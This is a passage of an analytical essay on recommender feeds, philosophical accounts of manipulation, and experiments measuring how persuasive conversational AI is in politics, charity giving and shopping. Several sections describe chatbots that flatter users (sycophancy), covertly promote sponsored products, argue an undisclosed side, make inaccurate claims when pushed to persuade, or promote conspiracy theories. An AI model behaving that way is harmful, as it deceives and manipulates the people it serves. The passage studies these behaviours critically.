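Feeds might change behaviour as well as political opinions. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed changes in behaviour on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. It gave these videos a higher score between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. Each user's boost ended once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

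Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app in the small hours than the second, and 2.18% more time overall. The effect on night-time use was still 3.6% eight weeks after the campaign. The effect on total use was around 1% for six weeks and then became too small to detect.

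According to the researchers, the recommender had been underestimating how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The boost put one such video into their feeds, they watched it, and the system learned from their response. It kept recommending more entertainment after the campaign ended. Relative to the control group, the share of gaming videos in people's feeds rose by almost 4%, while the share of videos about books fell by more than 2%. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans had tended to see before the campaign.

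On this account, the campaign revealed tastes that people already had. But the platform's logs would look much the same if the feed had changed what people wanted. Luo and colleagues argue that the effects of persuasion or novelty would have faded once the reminders stopped, and would not have rearranged the rest of the feed so systematically. Such a lasting and systematic change is good evidence that the recommender changed, but it doesn't rule out a change in the users as well, because someone who stays up late for a week may get into the habit. Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less and found that habits can outlast their cause by weeks.

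Either way, the result matters to anyone trying to improve a feed from the outside. The platform presented the campaign as help with sleep, but its recommender was still optimised for engagement and used people's responses to the campaign as data for increasing it. The researchers do not report whether anyone slept less. Some of the extra viewing may have been welcome, if people enjoyed the new videos and could sleep in the next day.

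### Division without an engagement ranking

If ranking causes political division on social media, removing it should help. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this in a simulation. They created 500 artificial users with profiles based on an American election survey, and had a language model decide what each one would post and repost and whom they would follow. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers.

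The simulated users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measure this with the E–I index:

E–I = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / all ties

The index averaged −0.84, which means about 92% of ties were within a party. A tenth of posts got 90% of all reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg overstate their result when they say that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms or any optimisation for engagement. In the basic version, the five posts from strangers were drawn from the most reposted, which is a simple engagement ranking. The better test is the version that showed strangers' posts newest first. It made attention much more equal, with the most popular user averaging 56 followers instead of 203. But it did not reduce the sorting by party, and it strengthened the link between partisanship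 and popularity. A ranking that favoured reasoned and empathetic posts weakened that link and slightly reduced the sorting, but also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

The simulation gives some reason to think that people would divide along party lines even with a neutral feed, because they choose whom to follow and what to share. It is weaker evidence on whether feeds change people, since it measures who follows whom and whose posts spread, not whether anyone's opinions change. Its users are also Republicans and Democrats played by a language model, which may make them more partisan than real ones, so the researchers present their findings as a starting point.

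Other work suggests that simulated users can be a rough guide to real ones. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), co-written by researchers at Meta, showed 13,835 simulated users real posts from X and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving news higher up the feed worked best on the simulated users. The researchers could compare only one method, adding more news to the feed, with an experiment on people, and the effect went in the same direction in both. But that comparison covered only engagement with news, which is easier to imitate than a friendship or a change of mind.

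### What short experiments can miss

An experiment that lasts weeks may miss an effect that builds up over years. By the usual standards, a study with 10,000 people in each group can reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.04 standard deviations. If a ranked feed raised hostility by 0.01 standard deviations every three months, a three-month study would most likely find nothing. If hostility kept rising at that rate, the total after ten years would be 0.4, close to a medium-sized effect. But the effect might level off once people got used to the feed, or fade, as the effect of the sleep campaign did.

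Randomised experiments also have trouble with effects on society as a whole. A simple model of one person's hostility shows why:

hostility = a + b × (own feed is ranked) + c × (share of people with ranked feeds)

In this formula b is the effect of a person's own feed, and c is the effect of living among people whose feeds are ranked. An experiment compares people with and without ranked feeds in the same society, so c affects both groups equally and drops out of the comparison. If ranking has pushed political parties towards outrage, as Facebook's staff warned, someone with a newest-first feed would still live under angrier parties and hear from friends who had read those parties' posts. An experiment could therefore correctly find that b was zero even if c was large.

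These limits mean that the 2020 studies cannot show that ranked feeds are harmless, but they are not evidence of harm either. c could be zero, or even negative if ranked feeds bring people useful information that they pass on to others. Claims about slow or society-wide effects need separate evidence, because short experiments would look the same whether or not such effects existed. The null results from Facebook and Instagram do rule out a large increase in the average person's hostility that comes simply from having a ranked feed, appears within a few months and wears off just as quickly without one.

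A platform could run a longer experiment by giving a small random group a different ranking for years, much as Facebook has kept one group free of advertisements, and surveying them regularly. This would measure slow effects on individuals, including any that take hold when people first join. It would not measure effects on society, because everyone in the study would share the same politicians, newspapers and friends. To estimate those, researchers would have to compare whole communities or countries that got ranked feeds at different times, and separate the feeds' influence from everything else that changed in those years.

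## When influence counts as manipulation

Experiments can show how much a feed changes people, but not whether it wrongs them. The fifth step of Lessig's argument is the moral claim that a system uses people when it steers them, without their knowledge, towards someone else's end that conflicts with their own. Philosophers usually discuss this kind of wrong as manipulation, but disagree about what manipulation is. Under some definitions most selling is manipulative, and under others software cannot manipulate anyone.

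### Four kinds of influence

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing someone's beliefs or choices by communicating with them. Suppose a man wants his sister to take the train to a wedding instead of flying. He could point out that the train is cheaper and only an hour slower. This is rational persuasion, because he gives her reasons she can weigh for herself. He could tell her the airline has cancelled her flight when he knows it hasn't. This is deception, which means intentionally getting someone to believe what one thinks is false. Or he could threaten to stop paying her rent, which she can't afford alone. This is coercion, because it leaves her only one acceptable choice.

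He could also spend the previous evening telling her about recent plane crashes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show that people can manipulate with true statements. The crashes happened, but he is using fear to persuade her where his arguments failed. If she gives in to the threat about the rent, she knows exactly why she is on the train, whereas after the crash stories she may think she simply made a sensible choice.

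Many cases are harder to classify. Graphic smoking warnings work partly by frightening people, often without telling them anything new, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, they are not obviously manipulative. So manipulation cannot simply be any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion.

### Hidden influence, trickery and carelessness

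One popular view is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. People can't correct for an influence they haven't noticed, whereas a shopper who knows that a sales assistant earns commission can give less weight to the assistant's praise for an expensive coat.

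But some manipulation seems to happen in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, retells an example in which Janice plans a trip to New York and her father keeps saying that he and her mother will be "sick with fear". She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, says Susser and colleagues would classify open influence like this as either coercion or persuasion, perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. This keeps their definition intact, but most people would call a guilt trip manipulative.

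Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, also imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours posts that stir up emotion. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still leaves the site more resentful of the left. If this is manipulation, telling users how a feed works would not be enough to end it.

Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, a car salesman stops being manipulative as soon as the buyer sees through him, even though his behaviour hasn't changed. This objection is weaker, because we can still blame the salesman for trying to manipulate the buyer, just as we can blame a liar who deceives no one.

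Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) treats manipulation as trickery. On this account, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what people think they have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. This explains the crash stories well, since the brother wants his sister to feel more afraid of flying than is warranted.

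Noggle judges an attempt to manipulate someone by the manipulator's own ideals, much as lying means saying what you believe to be false. Werner tests this account with the example of Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. When Egon influences people for his own benefit, he is leading them towards what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he can't be manipulating them, whatever methods he uses.

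Nagging is also a problem for the trickery account, because a teenager can nag a parent into buying a phone without causing any false belief or inappropriate emotion. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader account, on which manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, such as giving in to pressure against their better judgement. This account would cover someone who keeps scrolling past the bedtime they set themselves, although it is not yet clear that all manipulative pressure works this way.

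Klenk's own view is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reason to. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it. She hasn't tricked the voters, since their new beliefs are reasonable, but Klenk still counts this as manipulation because the politician chose the arguments for their effect and would have used something else if it had worked better.

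Klenk's account counts a lot of everyday influence as manipulation. People who dress up for a job interview rarely ask whether a suit gives anyone a reason to hire them, yet it would be odd to call them manipulators. Klenk accepts that a lot of ordinary selling would count, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. His position is consistent, but it makes the word less useful as an accusation, because someone who showed that a feed was manipulative in his sense would still have to show that it wronged anybody.

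Some philosophers no longer seek a single definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen holds that an influence is more manipulative the more typical features of manipulation it has, such as exploiting weaknesses or lacking transparency. Anne Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful to identify the feature that bothers people and ask whether it is really a problem.

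### Four dimensions for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues take a similar approach to AI. They describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on a definition themselves.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Such an incentive is often harmless. Software that picks maths exercises for pupils has an incentive to change what they believe, and it would be useless otherwise. A system may also have an incentive to influence people but never learn to act on it.

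Intent is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accidents, such as a harmful recommendation that a system makes once while trying options at random. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This is close to the as-if sense of pursuing an end. One possible test is to change how people respond to the system and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence.

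Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, but it is hard to say what people would need to know for an influence not to be covert. They might know that an algorithm chose their posts without knowing how it chooses or what the company trained it to do. Researchers can't rely on asking them, because people may be wrong about how a system works, and the question may prompt them to say that the system influenced them.

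Carroll and colleagues cite a definition in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. To apply this to a feed, we have to decide what the person would have had instead. The alternative could be random posts, the newest posts, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and each comparison may give a different answer.

Manipulation may not require harm either. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating someone for their own good still imposes an end on them. His view is close to Lessig's but goes further, because Lessig's fifth step applies only when the two ends conflict.

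### Three systems compared

Three examples show different ways a system can influence people. The first is a feed that ranks videos by how long each viewer is likely to watch them. The second is a chatbot that learned from users' ratings and tells a man that his weak business plan is brilliant. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The third is a chatbot on a website about a local vote on a bridge toll. Its operator has told it to argue for the toll using only accurate statements, and it doesn't mention this instruction.

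| | Feed ranked by viewing time | Chatbot that flatters | Chatbot that argues for the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | To show what holds attention, and to change tastes if training counts later viewing | To praise, if users rate praise highly | To convince, if training rewards following instructions |
| Intent | Weak if it only predicts viewing time, stronger if it plans ahead | Unclear, because praise may be a learned habit or a means to approval | Fairly strong, if it picks arguments to suit each voter |
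| Covertness | Partial, since viewers know that something selects the videos but not how | High, since the man takes the praise as an honest opinion | High until the operator discloses the instruction |
| Harm | Depends on the viewer and on the alternative | Likely if he invests his savings | Unclear, since voters may end up better informed or with a one-sided view |

The flattering chatbot is the strongest candidate for manipulation. Its influence is hidden, it gives the man a false belief, and its training rewarded praise whether or not the plan deserved it. If software can manipulate people at all, the chatbot seems to do so on all three accounts, although the original version of Noggle's account would also require it to have ideals of its own.

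On Noggle's broader account, the feed may manipulate someone who keeps watching against their better judgement, but not someone who happily spends a free evening on the same videos. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a feed might also learn to start people on a long series, so that they keep watching because of the time they have already spent. That would be a kind of trickery, because past hours are a bad reason to continue. On Klenk's account, the feed is manipulative for every viewer if the company chose the ranking to hold attention regardless of whether people had reason to watch.

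The accounts disagree most about the chatbot that argues for the toll. On the hidden-influence view, disclosing the instruction in one line at the top of the page could change the verdict, even if the chatbot's arguments stayed the same. On the trickery view, the chatbot isn't manipulative if voters come away with a well-founded opinion. On Klenk's view, the verdict depends on whether the operator would have switched to bad arguments if they had worked better. Two operators could therefore run identical chatbots with only one manipulating voters, and an outsider who read every conversation could not tell which.

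### Whether software can manipulate

Suppose software tests many notifications and keeps those that bring people back most often. It might end up sending messages that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though nobody intended this and the software has no intentions in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses. One could say that manipulation never requires intent, that it always does and so software can't manipulate, or that software manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

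In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) thinks manipulation is often the wrong charge against algorithms that select posts and advertisements. He argues that the standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many of these cases nobody can identify one.

People can manipulate without a clear plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but her presents still seem manipulative. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. By this standard, a company that keeps whichever notification works best, and never checks why it works, could be a manipulator.

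Dropping intent altogether would make the definition of manipulation too broad. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a case in which another person triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early days of a past relationship. That person has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but has not manipulated him. The paper suggests that the intention-free view could be revised to exclude such cases while still counting algorithms as manipulators.

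One way to do this would be to ask whether the behaviour exists because of its effect on people. Making Daniel want to drink presumably wasn't why the other person behaved that way, but the software still sends notifications because they brought people back. This test would also fit the as-if sense of intent that Carroll and colleagues use, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies to the word "purposefully" in the EU's draft ban on manipulative AI.

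Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not understand what a reason is. The argument is much less convincing for current conversational models, which can explain in detail the reasons for and against a choice. But this ability doesn't show that a model chooses what to say because it gives the user a reason.

Even if software can manipulate, people are still to blame. In the bridge toll case, the blame falls mainly on the operator, who chose the view and gave the instruction. Blame is harder to assign in the case of the flattering chatbot, because its developers may have wanted honest answers and used ratings as a poor proxy for them.

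### A hidden objective behind true statements

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) counts an AI system as manipulative if it secretly steers what people believe, feel or decide towards a goal they do not know about. By this definition, the chatbot that argues for the toll is probably manipulative, even though everything it tells people is true.

A hidden objective can make true statements misleading. Suppose there are twenty equally strong points about the toll, ten on each side, and the chatbot presents six, all in favour. If it had picked six at random, the chance that all of them would favour the toll is about 1 in 185. A voter who knows about the chatbot's instruction learns only that there are at least six good points in favour. But one who assumes the selection was fair will falsely conclude that the case for the toll is much stronger than the case against, so the trickery account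 also gives some support to the charge of manipulation.

But a hidden objective doesn't always have this effect. Suppose a doctor recommends a vaccine and fully explains its benefits and risks, without mentioning that the clinic earns a bonus for each injection. The patient has some right to know about the bonus. But if the doctor would have given the same advice without it, it is hard to see how the patient was manipulated.

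It seems better to ask whether people would have good reason to treat a message differently if they knew the objective behind it. The voter would have good reason to, because the instruction determined which facts they heard. Users of a feed often would too, if they had taken a post's position as a sign of its importance. The patient would not, since the advice was complete. This test doesn't cover all manipulation. Janice, for example, knows what her father wants and gives in anyway.

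This kind of manipulation is also difficult to measure by its results. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites Shen and colleagues, who found that AI agents with hidden incentives could change users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. The paper uses such changes to test whether a warning can protect people. But good arguments change beliefs too, so a change is evidence of manipulation only when compared with the change an honest adviser would have produced.

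### Newspapers and shops

People rarely know the aims of newspapers and shops either. Few readers know an editor's sales targets, and few shoppers know why a supermarket puts one cereal at eye level. If every hidden aim made influence manipulative, ordinary shopping would usually involve manipulation. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* makes the related point that people have always lived within structures that shape their choices, such as laws, schools and markets.

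Defenders of such arrangements add that some influence is unavoidable, since a supermarket has to put something at eye level and a feed has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to push his rival for a job off the train just before the doors close. The example shows that deliberate influence isn't always excusable just because some influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that a shop wrongs its customers by not telling them how it arranges its shelves.

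So the objection refutes the broad claim that a hidden objective is always manipulative. Most adults probably know that a social media company wants their attention, just as they know that a shop wants their money. But readers reasonably object when a newspaper prints an advertisement that looks like an article, because they would have read it more sceptically if they had known it was an advertisement. We can apply the same standard to feeds.

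Feeds also make a slant harder to notice. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets much the same front page, so critics and rival papers can point out what it omits. A personalised feed may show a selection that nobody else sees, and a chatbot can change its argument for each person.

Cosmos Institute is somewhat reassured that people generally ask chatbots for recommendations, whereas feeds make them unprompted. Asking gives people more control over the subject, but it may also make them less guarded, because they think they are consulting an adviser. Cohen associates manipulation with, among other features, influence that people would not expect in the situation. Readers of a newspaper known to support the bridge toll expect it to argue for the toll, but someone who asks a seemingly neutral chatbot about the vote does not expect it to take a side, so the operator's silence misleads them more.

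## How persuasive conversational models are

A chatbot that secretly argues for a bridge toll affects the vote only if it changes people's minds. Lessig's argument also depends on AI being persuasive, because in its seventh step he predicts that AI built to persuade will steer people more effectively than feeds do. Researchers have tested how conversational models influence political opinions, voting intentions, petition signing, donations and purchases.

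A feed can only choose among what people have posted, so if nobody has answered a voter's worry about the toll, it has no answer to show. A conversational model can write one immediately. If the voter objects, the model can respond to the objection or switch to another argument. The voter's replies also reveal reasons for their view that a record of clicks would not.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much conversation adds to a model's persuasiveness. Some participants read a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which moved their opinions by 6.9 percentage points. Others discussed the issue with the same model, and their opinions moved 3.6 points more. By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not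 clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The first study had nearly 77,000 participants, so it was well suited to detecting a difference of a few points.

The points in that study are on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. A ten-point effect means that average agreement ended up at, say, 60 instead of 50, not that one person in ten changed sides.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

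The researchers then varied the model and its instructions. The table shows how much each change added to the effect, and the starting effects that Hackenburg and colleagues give in the *Science* version.

| Change | Effect before (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 10.6 | +1.6 (projected) |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | +2.3 |
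| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | +0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers trained them all the same way. Among commercial models, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, which was thought to be the same size, and it was also more persuasive than the much larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's later training evidently made the difference, but outsiders cannot see what the company changed.

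To select the most persuasive reply, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This is much like a ranked feed, which selects from thousands of posts by predicted engagement. It is also a working version of one part of Clogger, the vote-winning machine that Fung and Lessig imagined.

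The method raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards at the large companies would not stop a determined campaigner from using one. But the campaigner would need training data. The researchers had tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, who reported their opinions before and after each one. Simply training models to imitate the most successful conversations added almost nothing to their persuasiveness.

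The small effect of personalisation is a bigger problem for Fung and Lessig, who expected much of Clogger's power to come from writing a different message for each voter. The researchers gave some models a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party, and no method of personalisation added more than a point. A platform with years of someone's messages would know far more. Even a model given no information about the person can respond to what they type, so the comparison measures only what a profile adds to an already responsive conversation.

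### More claims and less accuracy

Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. Instructions to use moral appeals or deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners listen sympathetically and draw out a voter's own experiences, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

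Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of these claims, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. The proportion was lower when models were told to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% under that instruction and 78% under the others. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims would then be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

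The evidence suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. After they controlled for the total number of claims, the number of false ones did not predict persuasion either. More likely, a model pushed to make many claims runs short of well-supported ones. Fung and Lessig's worry about Clogger's accuracy still stands, since false claims seem to work about as well as true ones.

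People seem to be bad at noticing false claims. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether the other side had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so accuracy depends mainly on the people who build and instruct the model.

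### Against debaters and canvassers

The same 2026 paper reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, with either a person or a model, without being told which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, since the most successful in most groups won up to £1,000 and the debaters chose the ten proposals themselves.

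| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

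The models moved people by roughly 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The coaching tool let debaters question the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After using it, they made over 50% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

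Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to replies similar in length and delay to the debaters'. Normally it replied within a second, at an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters.

The result suggests that these models outperform champion debaters by supplying more material in the same time, rather than by arguing better word for word. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared answers, as a real campaign's staff could. When messages are short, as in campaign texts, AI might have little advantage over an expert in any single exchange, but it could still hold a million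 exchanges at once, far more than a campaign could staff with experts.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £820,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. Much of the difference came from donors giving larger amounts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

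Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly direct debit. Canvassers who have to type to a stranger also can't use their voice and presence, which may be a large part of their skill. But the experiment does show that the advantage extends beyond survey answers.

### Voting intentions and petitions

Elections are a harder test because many voters already have firm opinions of the candidates. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an upcoming election. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

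In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (*Nature*, 2025), Vargiu and Nai put the American effect at two or three points on a 100-point scale of preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point. The closest comparison to the advertising estimate in Lin and colleagues' data is the share of people who said they would vote for the candidate the model supported, which rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

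Effects were larger elsewhere. In Canada, a model arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, increased the share who intended to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, removing personalisation made no significant difference, which agrees with the British results. All these figures are based on how people said they would vote when asked just after the conversation, not on how they actually voted.

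In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 5,267 participants a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds and had others talk with Claude 3.7 Sonnet about the same policy. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they were more persuasive than advertisements, with larger effects when they argued for the Democratic position.

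Better models may explain the change, but instructions probably matter too. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to build rapport, show compassion and use simple language, drawing on materials for training canvassers. It typically wrote about 280 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the models in the debating experiments wrote in one reply. This was roughly the style that had worked poorly in the large British study.

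Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, which meant giving their name and email address on another website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with an AI lasting about seven minutes increased signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

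The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Instructing the model to use any combination of the techniques raised it by 23.7 points. The chatbot increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mostly among those who didn't. AI may therefore help a campaign that only needs its own supporters to turn out, even if it doesn't win over anyone new.

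### Steering people towards a purchase

In the American election experiment, participants knew that the model would try to persuade them. Commercial persuasion can be harder to notice, because someone who asks for a recommendation expects the model to serve them. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to receive. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

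| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The second and third rows separate the effect of ranking, which a feed also does, from the effect of what a conversational model says. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but the model's own words made a large one. This comparison understates the power of ranking, because people could easily swipe through the chatbot's list, while a feed determines which of thousands of posts anyone sees.

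Only 22% of people who talked with the promoting chatbot reported any bias, and 15% did when it had instructions to hide what it was doing. The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. People evidently did not discount the chatbot's praise much when they knew about the sponsorship.

Participants could then swap their book for $1, and about two-thirds did, whichever system they had used. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 more percentage points in the groups with a promoting chatbot. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning this, so the chatbots may have found them something they would enjoy. But most participants preferred a dollar to their book, so they did not care much about the choice. The experiment shows how easily a hidden objective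 can settle a decision between similar options, but it is weaker evidence about choosing a doctor or a mortgage.

Distrust does seem to offer some protection in politics. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT had three turns to persuade people of a view held by most academic economists. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, so anyone with a partisan chatbot has a reason to make it look neutral.

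### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can help people. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still there two months later. Believers often know details that a general rebuttal ignores, and a model can answer the specific evidence that convinces them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to theories about events that are still developing, when there is less settled evidence to cite.

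A model can also argue for a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, conclude that people are not naturally more resistant to a misleading model than to an accurate one. But debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of a misleading conversation. Debunking also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect on the posts.

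Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. These safeguards work only if whoever runs the model wants them. They also don't prevent a model from presenting only the true statements that favour one side, as the chatbot arguing for the toll did.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within months. In the large British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and about a third of the American election effect lasted that long. Chen and colleagues found that support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower in-state college fees rose by about 13 points after a conversation and was still 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher had about the same effect, which faded at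 the same rate.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 people rated their opinions five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable lasting effect on donations to Save the Children when participants got a new chance to give about four and a half months later.

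An effect of 1.9 points is small, but it is surprising that a quarter of an hour of typing still made a difference most of a year later. A change that lasts this long is unlikely to come only from participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. An election campaign could hold its conversations in the final week, so the effect's slow fading would hardly matter. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would increase the effect or whether people would get used to them. That question matters more for an assistant that someone consults every day than for a campaign's chatbot.

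### Getting people to talk

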